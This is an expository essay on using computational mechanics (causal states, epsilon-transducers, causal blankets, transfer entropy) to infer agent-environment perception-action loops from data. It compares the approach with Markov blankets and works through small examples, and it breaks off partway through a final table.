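# Inferring perception-action loops from data with computational mechanics

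## Background: loops, causal states and transducers

A perception-action loop is the cycle in which an agent's actions change its environment and the environment's signals change the agent. For example, a thermostat receives a temperature reading every minute and sets the heater to on or off. The setting warms the room or lets it cool, which changes the next readings and, through them, the next settings. Animals, people and software agents form the same kind of loop with their environments, with many more symbols passing in each direction.

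Computational mechanics is a theory of optimal prediction for sequences of symbols. A history is the sequence of actions, observations or both recorded up to the present. The theory groups histories that have the same predicted future and uses each group as a state of a model. From a log of an agent's actions and observations, a researcher can model the agent, its environment or the two together without first guessing their internal mechanisms.

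"Recovering" a loop from such a log can mean several tasks of differing difficulty. Take a thermostat that turns the heater on below 19 degrees, turns it off above 21, and leaves the setting unchanged in between. One task is to find the variables exchanged. An engineer could record humidity, light and battery voltage in that room, but only the temperature reading and the heater setting carry influence across the boundary. One tool for this task is the causal blanket, the smallest summary of two processes' pasts that carries all the influence of each on the other's next step. Another task is to model the input-output behaviour, the rule that gives the settings for any sequence of readings. The most ambitious task is to find the internal mechanism. A metal strip with a magnet and a chip with one stored bit can follow exactly the same switching rule, in which case no log of readings and settings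 can distinguish them. Computational mechanics addresses the behavioural task directly. It also constrains the mechanism, since any proposed mechanism has to reproduce the behaviour of the inferred model.

The thermostat illustrates the main idea of the theory. A reading of 20 degrees does not determine the output by itself. The output also depends on whether the last reading outside the 19-to-21 band was cold or warm. This fact sorts every history longer than a few readings into one of two groups, and a forecaster who knows the group can ignore the rest of the history.

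### Histories, information and causal states

P(x | h) is the probability that the next symbol is x given the history h, and P(future | h) stands for the probabilities of all continuations, of every length, given h. X and Z are conditionally independent given Y if, once Y is known, learning X does not change the probabilities of Z.

The entropy H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x) measures uncertainty about X in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads two times in three has 0.918 bits, and a certain outcome has 0 bits. The conditional entropy H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty that remains about X once Y is known. The mutual information I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y) is the average drop in uncertainty about X from learning Y. It is symmetric, and it is zero when X and Y are independent. *Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 1999) suggests "effective variability" as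 an alternative for readers who find "uncertainty" too subjective.

Two histories h and h′ belong to the same causal state exactly when

P(future | h) = P(future | h′)

for futures of every length. Crutchfield (2017), in *The Origins of Computational Mechanics*, turns this into a dictum: "Do not distinguish histories that lead to the same predictions of the future." One can picture the grouping as a series of refinements. Put together all histories that give the same probabilities for the next symbol, then split those groups wherever the probabilities for the next two symbols differ, then the next three, and so on. The causal states are the limit of the splitting.

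Each new symbol extends the history, and the longer history also belongs to a causal state. This defines transitions between causal states, each with a probability. The states and transitions make up the epsilon-machine, the smallest optimal predictive model of a process without inputs.

Shalizi and Crutchfield write that causality enters the definition of causal states only in "an extremely weak sense", roughly a probabilistic version of David Hume's regular succession of one kind of event after another. In *Blind Construction of Optimal Nonlinear Recursive Predictors for Discrete Sequences*, Shalizi and Shalizi leave open whether the states are causal in the stronger sense that concerns interventions, and keep the name "causal" because the alternatives are more awkward.

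### The Even Process

The Even Process is a standard example of why causal states are useful. It has two states. From state 1 it emits A and stays, or emits B and moves to state 2, each with probability 1/2. From state 2 it always emits B and returns to state 1. The number of Bs between any two As is therefore even, possibly zero.

An observer who has seen at least one A can work out the state. If an even number of Bs has followed the last A, the process is in state 1 and the next symbol is A with probability 1/2. If the number is odd, the process is in state 2 and A cannot come next. Every history that contains an A leads to one of these two predictions, so the process has two causal states.

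A forecaster that keeps only the last n symbols, as a finite-order Markov model does, can still forecast correctly if those symbols include an A. If they are all Bs, it must rely on long-run frequencies. The process spends 2/3 of its time in state 1 and 1/3 in state 2, because half of all visits to state 1 lead to one visit to state 2. Carrying those proportions forward through n Bs gives a probability of 2/3 for state 1 when n is even and 1/2 when n is odd. The forecast probability of A is then 1/3 or 1/4, respectively, whereas the full history would give the correct value, 1/2 in state 1 or 0 in state 2.

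Lengthening the window makes the all-B window rarer but does not correct this forecast, and it enlarges the model. With n = 10 the model needs an entry for each of 232 possible windows, and the process still produces ten Bs in a row in one window out of 32. Shalizi and Shalizi point out that Markov models with windows of variable length fail in the same way. Each state in such a model corresponds to a single ending of the history, while each causal state of the Even Process covers infinitely many endings, so the number of states in the model grows without bound.

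### Why these states, and how much they store

Causal states have four properties that make them attractive targets for inference. Shalizi and Crutchfield prove all four for discrete-time stationary processes, whose statistics do not change over time.

Causal states are sufficient, meaning that they predict the future as well as the entire history does. This follows from their definition, which groups together histories that give the same probabilities for the future.

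The causal states are also minimal. If another grouping of histories predicts equally well, none of its groups can mix histories from two causal states, because the forecast for a mixed group would average two different distributions, which raises the uncertainty. Leaving aside histories of probability zero, each group therefore lies inside one causal state, so the grouping either matches the causal states or subdivides some of them without improving prediction. The same argument shows that the causal states are unique, because a grouping with equal predictive power and equal entropy subdivides none of them and differs only in its labels.

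The epsilon-machine is unifilar, meaning that the present state and the symbol just seen determine the next state. If two histories give the same probabilities for every future, they do so for every future that starts with B, and so they still give the same probabilities after B arrives. Once an observer knows the state of a unifilar model, they never lose track of it. With a model that is not unifilar, the observer generally has to keep a belief state, which is a probability distribution over hidden states given the history so far.

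The minimality result applies only among groupings of histories. A generator whose hidden states are not functions of the history can be smaller than the epsilon-machine, which is one reason not to treat the number of causal states as the number of parts in an agent. Even the minimal set of causal states can be infinite, as it is for some simple processes.

Statistical complexity is the entropy of the distribution over causal states, C = −Σ π(s) log₂ π(s), where π(s) is the long-run share of time in state s. It is the average amount of information about the history that an optimal predictor must store. For the Even Process the shares are 2/3 and 1/3, so C is 0.918 bits. The entropy rate is the average uncertainty about the next symbol given the state. Four small example processes from *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (Barnett and Crutchfield, 2014) show how much the two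 quantities can differ. The Golden Mean Process never emits two 0s in a row and otherwise behaves like a fair coin.

| Process | Causal states | Statistical complexity (bits) | Entropy rate (bits per symbol) | Mutual information of past and future (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Strict alternation of 0 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Golden Mean Process | 2 | 0.918 | 0.667 | 0.252 |
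| Even Process | 2 | 0.918 | 0.667 | 0.918 |

The coin is as random as a binary process can be and stores nothing. The Golden Mean Process shares only about a quarter of a bit between past and future, yet a predictor must hold 0.918 bits to make use of it. (Barnett and Crutchfield print 0.918 as the entropy rate of the last two processes. That appears to be a slip, since their own formula gives 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0, or 0.667.)

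### From processes to channels

An epsilon-machine describes a process that runs by itself. A thermostat does not: its settings depend on readings that come from outside. The object to model is then a channel, a rule that gives the probabilities of output sequences for every input sequence. Barnett and Crutchfield extended the theory to this case. Let h now be a joint history of inputs and outputs. Two such histories belong to the same causal state of the channel when

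P(future outputs | future inputs, h) = P(future outputs | future inputs, h′)

for every sequence of future inputs. The future inputs in this formula do not imply foresight. They make the comparison a broad one: two histories count as equivalent only if the channel would respond in the same way to anything that might come next. Barnett and Crutchfield mostly assume that the channel is free of anticipation, so that no output depends on a later input.

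A transducer is a machine with internal states that takes inputs and produces outputs, possibly at random. The epsilon-transducer is built from the channel's causal states and is the channel's smallest optimal predictive model. The four properties carry over with nearly the same proofs. Unifilarity now means that the present state, the input and the output together fix the next state. The thermostat's epsilon-transducer has two states, "last extreme reading cold" and "last extreme reading warm". In the cold state, a cold or middling reading produces "on" and leaves the state unchanged, and a warm reading produces "off" and moves the machine to the warm state. The warm state follows the same rules with "cold" and "warm" swapped, and "on" and "off" swapped.

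Unlike a process, a channel has no state distribution of its own. Its statistical complexity depends on the input, because different inputs drive it through its states in different proportions. Barnett and Crutchfield illustrate this with a channel that outputs 1 only when the present input and the previous one are both 0. Its causal state is the previous input. An endless run of 1s keeps the channel in one state, so its complexity is 0 bits, while fair coin flips give it a complexity of 1 bit. Similarly, a thermostat that receives only cold readings because the furnace has broken would appear to have no memory. To get a measure that depends only on the channel, Barnett and Crutchfield take the largest complexity that any input process can induce.

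A worse problem with using a single input source is that the statistics of the input process and those of the output process do not identify the channel between them. Another of their channels tracks whether it has received an even or odd number of 1s since the last 0. It copies its input when the number is even and flips it when the number is odd. This channel turns the Even Process into a Golden Mean Process with the symbols swapped, but so do infinitely many others.

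### Closing the loop

Barnett and Crutchfield (2014) describe the perception-action loop as two epsilon-transducers, each taking the other's output as its input. They offered this as a direction for research, in a few paragraphs at the end of their paper, and the terms in current use are more recent. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the environment channel (observations given actions), the agent channel (actions given observations) and the joint process, which is the action-observation record that the two produce when coupled. The joint process has no outside input, so an ordinary epsilon-machine models it, while each channel has an epsilon-transducer. The three models group the same histories by different criteria, and in general their states do not coincide.

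If the action comes first within each step, the probability of a whole record is a product of alternating factors:

P(a₁ o₁ … a_T o_T) = Π P(a_t | h_t) × P(o_t | h_t, a_t)

where h_t is the history before step t. The first factor in each pair belongs to the agent and the second to the environment. Coupling two known channels is therefore easy, one step at a time. *Information Thermodynamics of Agents* (2025) adds that when both sides have finite memory, the agent's memory, the action, the observation and the environment's hidden state taken together form a finite-state Markov chain, a process whose present value alone fixes the probabilities of the next.

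Recovering the channels from the record needs more care because the loop is closed. Each side's output is the other side's input, and no experimenter sets either. *From monoliths to modules* (2025) warns that feedback can change the distributions involved, since past outputs influence future inputs by a route outside the channel under study. In the thermostat example, suppose an analyst estimates the probability of a cold reading at noon given the heater settings for the whole hour. If the heater goes from off to on at 12:01, the noon reading was certainly cold. But the 12:01 setting was a response to the noon temperature and had no effect on it. Conditioning on the full sequence of settings therefore puts later information into what should be a model of how the room responds to the heater. The factors in the product above avoid this because they condition each observation only on what came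 before it.

The transducer description also does not specify what is inside the agent. *Agentic Information Theory* (2025) describes a cognitive agent as a transducer from observations to internal variables and assumes, unless it states otherwise, that the agent's internal model is effectively the epsilon-machine of the process it observes. This modelling assumption applies to a well-adapted agent. It does not follow from the definition of an epsilon-transducer, and a badly adapted agent has an epsilon-transducer too.

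### Where the theory came from

Computational mechanics grew out of the study of chaos. In James Crutchfield's account, physicists around 1980 learned to reconstruct the geometry of a chaotic system's motion from a single series of measurements, and by 1987 they could sometimes estimate its equations of motion the same way. The second method worked only if the researcher chose a suitable family of functions, and its failures didn't indicate where to look for a better one. Crutchfield and Karl Young's 1989 paper, *Inferring Statistical Complexity*, removed that choice by defining states in terms of predictions. It introduced causal states, the epsilon-machine and statistical complexity, and took its idea of a hierarchy of machines from automata theory.

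Lecture slides by Cosma Shalizi trace the idea back through Peter Grassberger's forecasting complexity (1986) and Frank Knight's prediction process (1975) to the philosopher Wesley Salmon's "statistical relevance basis" (1971). For a decade, the optimality of epsilon-machines rested more on plausibility than on published proof. Shalizi and Crutchfield supplied the proofs in a 1999 working paper, which appeared in a journal in 2001. Shalizi's 2001 doctoral thesis extended the theory to systems with inputs. Barnett and Crutchfield later gave a more general treatment. The earlier definition of a causal-state transducer required unifilarity, whereas they derive it from the equivalence relation and show that the two definitions agree.

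Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, arrived at closely related objects in a different way. Their usual model of an environment is the partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP), in which each action changes a hidden state with fixed probabilities and yields an observation that only partly reveals the state. A policy is the rule that sets the probabilities of the agent's next action based on its history. So a POMDP defines an environment channel and a policy defines an agent channel. A POMDP's hidden states are hard to learn from data because nobody observes them.

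*Predictive Representations of State*, by Littman, Sutton and Singh (2001), proposed modelling environments without hidden states. It defines a test as a short sequence of actions and the observations that might follow; the test succeeds if those observations occur when the actions are taken. A predictive state representation describes the present situation by the success probabilities of a few tests that together determine the probabilities of all other tests. Littman and colleagues proved that for any environment with a finite POMDP, a linear version needs no more tests than the smallest such POMDP has states.

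Their example shows how the scheme differs from a list of causal states. An environment has five positions in a row. The action "float" moves it one step left or right at random, and "reset" sends it to the rightmost position. The observation is 1 if a reset occurs when it is already there, and 0 otherwise. Predictions depend only on the number of floats since the last reset. A reset yields a 1 with probability 1 after no floats, 0.5 after one or two, 0.375 after three or four, and so on down towards 0.2. Each number of floats gives a different pair of predictions for "reset now" and "float, then reset". The environment therefore has infinitely many causal states, although five hidden positions generate all its behaviour and five tests are enough for a linear predictive state representation.

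*Predictive State Representations* (Singh, James and Rudary, 2012) relates causal states to linear predictive state representations through an infinite table. The table has a row for each history and a column for each test, and each cell gives the probability that the test succeeds after that history. Two histories are in the same causal state when their rows are identical, so the number of causal states is the number of distinct rows. The size of a linear predictive state representation is the table's rank, the number of linearly independent columns. A table of finite rank can have infinitely many distinct rows. The paper also cites a rank-three system of Herbert Jaeger's that no finite POMDP can reproduce.

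Baltieri and colleagues connect the two traditions by identifying the epsilon-transducer of the environment channel with an idealised predictive state representation that uses every possible test instead of a chosen few. They then reverse the roles of actions and observations to define tests for an agent. Each test measures how probable a sequence of actions is given a sequence of future observations, and two histories are equivalent when the agent would respond to every such observation sequence with the same action probabilities.

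## Finding the variables that pass between agent and environment

A transducer needs an input and an output, and the models described so far assume that someone has already chosen them. Baltieri and colleagues, for example, begin with finite sets of actions and observations. Raw recordings are rarely divided this way, and an input or output may be a combination of recorded variables, as when a household robot reacts only to its distance from the nearest object.

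*Causal blankets* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to find the variables that pass between agent and environment. The method starts from two recorded processes, X for the agent and Y for the environment. The features of Y that help to predict X are the sensory variables, and the features of X that help to predict Y are the active variables. Neither process has to be Markovian or to have reached a steady state. The analyst has to supply the split into X and Y, and the method does not correct a bad one. If the robot's log lists the pressure sensor in its gripper among the objects in the kitchen, the method treats the sensor as part of the environment.

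### A summary of one process for predicting another

Let x and y be the histories of X and Y up to the present. A dynamical sufficient statistic of X with respect to Y is a running summary U that satisfies two conditions:

- Precedence: U is a function of x. It uses nothing from the future and nothing from Y.
- Sufficiency: P(next Y | U, y) = P(next Y | x, y). A forecaster who has Y's own history and the summary can discard the rest of x without predicting Y's next value any worse.

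Because y appears on both sides of the second condition, the summary need not hold anything that Y's own history already provides. The complete history x satisfies both conditions, so the useful question is which summary is smallest. Theorem 1 of *Causal blankets* answers it with an equivalence relation. Two histories x and x′ of the agent are equivalent when

P(next Y | x, y) = P(next Y | x′, y)

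for every history y of the environment. The smallest summary records which class x falls into.

Nothing smaller will do, for much the same reason that causal states are minimal: a summary that merged two classes would give a single forecast where, for some y, the two classes require different ones. The smallest summary is also unique up to relabelling, as causal states are. (The argument needs each pair of histories x and y to have positive probability. Where some pairs never occur, the record leaves the corresponding comparisons open.)

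The construction resembles that of causal states, but it groups the histories of one process by what they imply for a different process. It also looks only one step ahead, which has a drawback.

### The causal blanket

A causal blanket is the smallest summary of both histories that is sufficient in both directions. Proposition 1 of *Causal blankets* shows that every pair of processes has one, which is unique up to relabelling and splits into two parts. The sensory part is the smallest dynamical sufficient statistic of Y with respect to X, and the active part is the smallest one of X with respect to Y. In practice, one applies Theorem 1 twice, once to find each part.

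Every pair of processes has a causal blanket, even a pebble and the river around it, so finding one is no evidence that X is an agent. Blankets differ in how much they simplify. The blanket is a constant if X and Y are unrelated, and it is as large as the record itself if every detail of each matters to the other. Rosas and colleagues propose a boundary test, the synergistic coefficient, that scores the quality of a given split.

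### Four copying bits

In a simple example, an agent consists of two bits, a memory m and an actuator a, and its environment consists of two more, e and s. All four bits update at once. At each step, m copies s, a copies m, e copies a, and s copies e, and each copy is independently flipped with probability 0.1. Values therefore travel around a ring from s to m to a to e and back to s.

The environment's next state consists of a new e, which is a noisy copy of a, and a new s, which is a noisy copy of the old e. So for any fixed environment history, two agent histories give the same forecast exactly when they end with the same a. The equivalence relation therefore has two classes, a = 0 and a = 1. The same reasoning applied to environment histories gives the classes s = 0 and s = 1, so the causal blanket is (s, a). The memory m is not in the blanket, although it will affect the environment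 two steps from now. That effect must first pass through the next a, which will be in the blanket at the next step.

The example also shows a gap in the definition. As printed, the definition allows the blanket to be any function of the two histories together, but the proof of Proposition 1 takes one part from each. Let r be a bit that equals 0 when s and a agree and 1 when they differ. A forecaster with the agent's history knows a and can recover s from r, and one with the environment's history knows s and can recover a. So r is sufficient in both directions and uses one bit where (s, a) uses two, but it has no sensory or active part. Requiring the blanket to consist of a function of x and a function of y restores uniqueness and the split into sensory and active parts, and Rosas and colleagues presumably intended this requirement.

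Transfer entropy measures how much passes through the blanket. It is the information that one process's past adds about the other's next step, beyond the other's own past:

T(X→Y) = H(next Y | y) − H(next Y | x, y)

Rosas and colleagues prove that this quantity stays the same when any dynamical sufficient statistic replaces x, so the blanket loses none of it. For the ring, the new s contributes nothing to T(X→Y) because it copies e, which the environment's history already includes, so only the new e can contribute. Someone who knows the value of a can predict the new e with an error probability of 0.1, so the remaining uncertainty is H(0.1) = 0.469 bits, where H(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p.

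A forecaster with only the environment's history can do better than guess. The value of s two steps ago went to m, then to a, and is about to reach e. After three noisy copies the result differs from the original if one or three of them flipped, which has probability 3 × 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.1³ = 0.244. The transfer entropy is

H(0.244) − H(0.1) = 0.802 − 0.469 ≈ 0.33 bits per step.

The ring is symmetric between agent and environment, so the value from environment to agent is also 0.33 bits. The new e has one bit of entropy, of which 0.20 bits come from the environment's past, 0.33 from the agent, and 0.47 from noise.

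Conditioning on full histories is hard with limited data, so analysts often keep only the present values. Chen, Leighton and colleagues (2026) did this for the tracks of bacteria, worms and flies in *A behavior-environment information loop drives sensory navigation*, using sensory variables they chose in advance. For bacteria and worms, the variable was whether they were heading up or down a chemical gradient. The paper points out that the one-step value is an upper bound on the full-history value. In the ring the bound is loose, because the four bits are independent of each other at any one moment. The present e and s therefore give no information about the new e, and the one-step transfer entropy is 1 − 0.469 = 0.53 bits, which is 60% above the full-history value.

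Their model of a swimming bacterium, which alternates between straight runs and tumbles that reorient it, illustrates the two directions of transfer. If the bacterium ends its runs equally often whether it is heading up or down the gradient, the transfer from sensing to behaviour is zero. If outside disturbances turn it as fast during runs as tumbling does, the transfer from behaviour to sensing is zero. Across parameter settings, the geometric mean of the two transfers correlated with progress up the gradient with an R² of 0.9, compared with about 0.4 for the square root of the sensing-to-behaviour transfer alone.

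The result depends on the time step, because the theory works in discrete time, where "next" means the next recorded value. Suppose the log of the ring keeps only every second step. Between one record and the next, m receives the old value of e, a receives that of s, e receives that of m, and s receives that of a. Every bit on each side then helps to predict the other side, so the blanket grows from two bits to all four. An analyst using this log would conclude that the agent has no private memory, even though the agent has not changed.

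A hidden variable can also make one variable appear to influence another when it doesn't. Suppose a hidden fair coin is flipped at every step, X copies the result one step later, and Y copies it two steps later. X then predicts the next Y perfectly and Y's own past doesn't help, so the transfer entropy from X to Y is one bit. But setting X by hand would not affect Y. Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that when variables go unrecorded, their blankets are causal only in Clive Granger's sense, in which one series causes another if its past improves forecasts of the other. Establishing causation in the ordinary sense requires an intervention or a convincing argument that the record omits nothing relevant.

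### Why not use a Markov blanket?

The best-known formal boundary between an agent and its environment comes from the free energy principle, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. On this theory, anything that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings behaves as if it were inferring the state of those surroundings. The boundary is a Markov blanket, a term that Judea Pearl introduced for statistical models in general. As Parr, Da Costa and Friston define it in *Markov blankets, information geometry and stochastic thermodynamics* (2019), the blanket consists of sensory and active states that make the internal and external states conditionally independent:

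p(internal, external | blanket) = p(internal | blanket) × p(external | blanket)

All the variables in this formula refer to the same moment, which is the main difference from a causal blanket. Rosas and colleagues raise two objections to the formula, and the ring illustrates the first objection well.

A snapshot does not show which way the loop runs. The ring carries four values, each in a different place at any moment, and they stay independent because they are never combined. This makes m and e independent given s and a, so (s, a) satisfies the definition. The pair (m, e) also satisfies it, as a blanket between s and a. Reversing every arrow, so that m copies a, a copies e, e copies s and s copies m, leaves the same-time probabilities unchanged. Replacing the ring with four unconnected coins also leaves them unchanged. Causal blankets distinguish all three cases. The blanket is (e, m) for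 the reversed ring, because the agent now reads e and the environment reads m, and it is a constant for the coins.

The other objection concerns memory. If the internal and external states are independent given the blanket, the information they share cannot exceed the information that the internal states share with the blanket, which in turn cannot exceed the blanket's entropy. Everything the agent knows about its environment must therefore be present in its current sensors and actuators. A delivery robot that finds a door locked, turns a corner and now faces a blank wall can break this condition. Its memory and the door still share up to one bit, while the camera image and the wheel command contain no information about the door. A Markov blanket requires the internal and external states to share no information given the blanket, so the robot has no Markov blanket with these sensors and actuators.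 It does have a causal blanket, because sufficiency conditions each side's next step on that side's complete history, including its memory.

Virgo, Rosas and Biehl (2022) generalise the point in *Embracing sensorimotor history*. They argue that we rarely have reason to expect independence given the present sensory and motor states, and often have reason to expect dependence. But independence follows under mild assumptions given the history of those states.

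### Replies from the free energy literature

Friston's group had already responded to a related critique by Martin Biehl and others. Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, concede that a restriction on which variables influence which does not in general imply a Markov blanket, or the reverse. They then limit the principle to systems that have both. Their argument rests on a matrix equation for systems in a steady state:

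J = (Q − Γ)K

An entry of J gives the effect of one variable on another's rate of change. An entry of K is zero when two variables are conditionally independent given the rest. Γ is the strength of the noise, and Q describes solenoidal flow, the part of the motion that circulates along contours of equal probability and leaves the distribution unchanged. Q mixes the variables, so a zero in J need not match a zero in K. Friston and colleagues therefore require the entries of Q that link internal or active states to external or sensory ones to be zero. Internal and active states then respond only to each other and to the sensory states, and conditional independence holds as well.

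These added conditions supply the directions of influence that a snapshot lacks, but they also narrow the theory. In a footnote, Friston and colleagues list an "interesting exception" to their general form, in which external states influence sensory states, sensory states influence internal states, internal states influence active states, and active states influence external states. The four-bit ring, arguably the simplest perception-action loop, has this wiring.

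On memory, Parr, Da Costa and colleagues (2021) reply in *Memory and Markov Blankets* that the independence holds only for the steady-state distribution. When someone hears a phone number, conditioning on that particular input at that time moves the probabilities away from the steady state. While the probabilities return to it, internal and external states can depend on each other even given the present state of the blanket. Parr and colleagues simulated a system with one internal, one blanket and one external variable, and found that such a dependence appeared after the start and then died away.

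This shows that a Markov blanket and some memory are compatible. I don't think it helps the delivery robot.

The steady-state distribution describes a moment picked at random from the long run. If the robot usually has information about the building that its camera does not show at that moment, the steady state includes this dependence between robot and building, and the same-time condition fails.

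One can measure whether the condition holds in a particular system. Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, simulated a two-chemical reaction in which spots grow, divide, compete for material and die. The internal state was the average concentration of one chemical in a spot's core, the external state was its average in a ring just outside the spot, and the proposed blanket was the net flow of both chemicals across the edge. The internal and external states shared 0.075 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If the flow were a Markov blanket, conditioning on it would have brought this close to zero, but it raised the shared information to 0.130 nats.

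Pearson's explanation is that the flow depends on the difference in concentration between the two sides, so for a given flow, a higher concentration inside implies a higher one outside. Conditioning on the concentrations at the edge instead lowered the figure only to 0.061. A surrounding band about as thick as a spot's radius did separate the spot from everything beyond it, as it would in any field with short-range interactions. The experiment counts against two natural choices of boundary variable, but Pearson did not search for a better partition of the full field, so one may exist.

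More recent work on the free energy principle often states the condition for whole trajectories. In *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026), internal and external states are independent given the blanket's path over time, which is close to what Virgo and colleagues recommend. Beck and Ramstead's *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) derives this version from the absence of direct influence between inside and outside. Once the boundary's path is fixed, it acts as a known driving force on two separate systems. Beck and Ramstead add that systems with this structure do not generally have a same-time blanket in their steady state.

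Beck and Ramstead also take on the task that causal blankets leave to the analyst. Their algorithm labels each recorded element as internal, boundary or environment, and lets the labels change over time so that an object can move or exchange material with its surroundings. It labelled the parts of a Newton's cradle, a burning fuse, the Lorenz attractor (a standard chaotic system) and a simulated cell as a person would. The right answer is obvious beforehand in these simple cases, so they are weak evidence that the algorithm would work on a recording where nobody knows where the agent ends.

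### Precursors and the missing internal states

*Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns* (Biehl and Polani, 2017) defined perceptions by their effects before *Causal blankets* did. It starts from an environment and an agent's memory that together form a Markov chain with known probabilities. Two environment states count as the same perception if they have the same effect on the agent's next memory state, whatever its present memory state. Actions are defined the same way, with agent and environment swapped. For the ring, this yields s and a. *Causal blankets* uses histories instead of states, so the idea can be applied when the recorded variables are not Markovian.

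Biehl and Polani also consider agents that are not a fixed set of variables, such as the gliders that travel across the grid in Conway's Game of Life. In their definition, a pattern acts if a different pattern could have occupied the same cells, in the same surroundings, and continued differently.

In *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent*, Ay and Löhr (2016) formalise the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's notion of the "Umwelt", the part of the world that an animal can perceive and affect. They treat two world states as the same if they give the same probabilities for all sensor readings under every possible sequence of actions. The Umwelt therefore covers everything the agent could ever find out. In the ring, with s as the reading, it contains both e and s, because e shows up in s one step later. The sensory part of the causal blanket covers only what reaches the agent next, which in the ring is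 s.

An Umwelt may have no dynamics of its own. In a small example from Ay and Löhr, the agent can only observe. In state 1 its sensor shows 0 or 1 with equal probability. The world then moves with equal probability to state 2, which always shows 0, or state 3, which always shows 1. Both lead to state 4, where the world stays and the sensor shows fair coin flips forever. The readings from state 1 onwards are also fair coin flips, so the Umwelt merges states 1 and 4. But state 1 leads to states 2 and 3, which the agent can tell apart, while state 4 leads only to itself, so the merged class does not determine the probabilities of the next class. Ay and Löhr prove that, under some continuity conditions, there are always other world dynamics that produce the same readings without this problem.

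Causal blankets have a related weakness because they group histories only by their consequences for the next step. Suppose X is a series of fair coin flips, and each new value of Y copies the flip just before the latest one. The active part of the blanket is then that older flip. At the next step, it will have to be what is now the latest flip. Neither the present blanket nor the next symbol of X contains that flip, so they aren't enough to update the blanket. An epsilon-transducer from X to Y avoids this problem because it groups histories by their consequences for the whole future. It stores both flips, using four states where the blanket has two values, and is unifilar.

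A blanket identifies what crosses the boundary at each step but does not model what lies on either side. Rosas and colleagues left the construction of internal states to a later publication. As of December 2026, neither that publication nor any test of causal blankets on recorded data appears to have come out. Baltieri and colleagues, including Rosas, take the actions and observations as given and then construct the states. If the sensory and active parts of a blanket take finitely many values, an analyst could record them over time and use the two sequences as the observations and actions of a transducer.

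## Testing whether the boundary is well drawn

Every two-part split has a causal blanket, so even a badly placed boundary yields sensory and active variables. *Causal blankets* therefore gives a measure of how well a split fits a perception-action loop, in which each side responds to the other's past and then takes its next step independently. A split fits badly if the two sides' next steps still depend on each other given both histories.

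The synergistic coefficient measures that dependence:

ξ = log₂ [ P(next X, next Y | x, y) / (P(next X | x, y) × P(next Y | x, y)) ]

Here x and y are again the histories of agent and environment. Each step of the record has its own value of ξ, which is positive when the two next values occur together more often than they would if independent, and negative when they do so less often. The mean of ξ is the mutual information between the two next values given both histories, so it is never negative, and it is zero only if ξ is zero at every step that can occur.

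### What a coefficient of zero implies

According to Proposition 2 of *Causal blankets*, if ξ is always zero, the whole trajectories of X and Y are independent given the whole trajectory of the blanket.

The proof starts from the probability of a complete record, which is a product with one factor, P(next X, next Y | x, y), for each step. When ξ is zero, each factor splits into P(next X | x, y) × P(next Y | x, y). The sensory part s of the blanket contains everything in y that helps to predict the next X, so the first of these equals P(next X | x, s). Likewise, the other equals P(next Y | y, a), where a is the active part. Collecting the terms gives

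P(record) = [Π P(next X | x, s)] × [Π P(next Y | y, a)]

For a fixed blanket trajectory, the left bracket depends only on what the agent does and the right bracket only on what the environment does, so the agent and environment are conditionally independent given that trajectory.

The last step works only if s comes from the environment's history alone and a from the agent's alone. Rosas and colleagues state the result for any summary that is sufficient in both directions, but that version is false. The bit r from the four-bit ring, which indicates whether s and a agree, is again a counterexample, because r and the agent's trajectory together determine s.

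The proof also assumes that the record has no beginning. A real record has one, so the two sides' starting histories must also be independent given the blanket. For example, two sealed boxes stamped with the same serial number before the recording starts have a coefficient of zero and a constant blanket, but their trajectories are not independent.

### How much the blanket carries

Rosas and colleagues relate the coefficient to integrated information, a measure of how much a system's behaviour exceeds that of its parts taken separately. Their version is the information lost by a model in which each side depends only on its own past:

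Φ = H(next X | x) + H(next Y | y) − H(next X, next Y | x, y)

Adding and subtracting H(next X | x, y) and H(next Y | x, y) splits this into three parts:

Φ = [H(next X | x) − H(next X | x, y)] + [H(next Y | y) − H(next Y | x, y)] + [H(next X | x, y) + H(next Y | x, y) − H(next X, next Y | x, y)]

The three bracketed terms are the transfer entropy from Y to X, the transfer entropy from X to Y, and the mean of ξ. The blanket accounts fully for both transfer entropies, because a dynamical sufficient statistic preserves them, but it does not account for the mean of ξ.

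*The relation between Granger causality and directed information theory* (2012) decomposes the mutual information between entire time series in the same way, into two directional terms and an instantaneous one. So Φ is how much the mutual information between the two records grows at each step.

Researchers dispute whether Φ should be called "integrated information". Oizumi, Tsuchiya and Amari (2015), in *A unified framework for information integration based on information geometry*, call it stochastic interaction. They object that it can exceed all the information the system's past contains about its present, and they propose a measure that cuts only the links from past to present. *Measuring integrated information from the decoding perspective* (2015) reports the same fault in an earlier integration measure, which stayed above zero in a simulated system with no coupling between its units.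 For example, if a new hidden coin flip sets both X and Y at each step, Φ is 1 bit although nothing passes between them. A high Φ is therefore weak evidence for a loop, and it is better to report the three terms separately.

### The copying ring with a shared flip

In the original ring, where values travel from s to m to a to e and back to s, each copy flips independently and the mean coefficient is zero. Suppose instead that a single random event, such as a voltage surge, flips both m and e with probability 0.1, and that both are otherwise copied correctly.

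Each bit on its own still flips with probability 0.1, so the next-step probabilities for each side are the same as before and the blanket is still (s, a). (An exactly shared flip makes some pairs of histories impossible, so this statement relies on the copying rules, which cover every pair.) The coefficient does change. When neither bit flips, the joint probability is 0.9 where independent flips would give 0.81, so ξ = log₂(0.9/0.81) = 0.15 bits. When both flip, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.01, so ξ = log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. The mean is

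0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits,

which is H(0.1), the entropy of the shared event.

| Bits per step | Independent flips | Shared flip of m and e |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer entropy, agent to environment | 0.33 | 0.30 |
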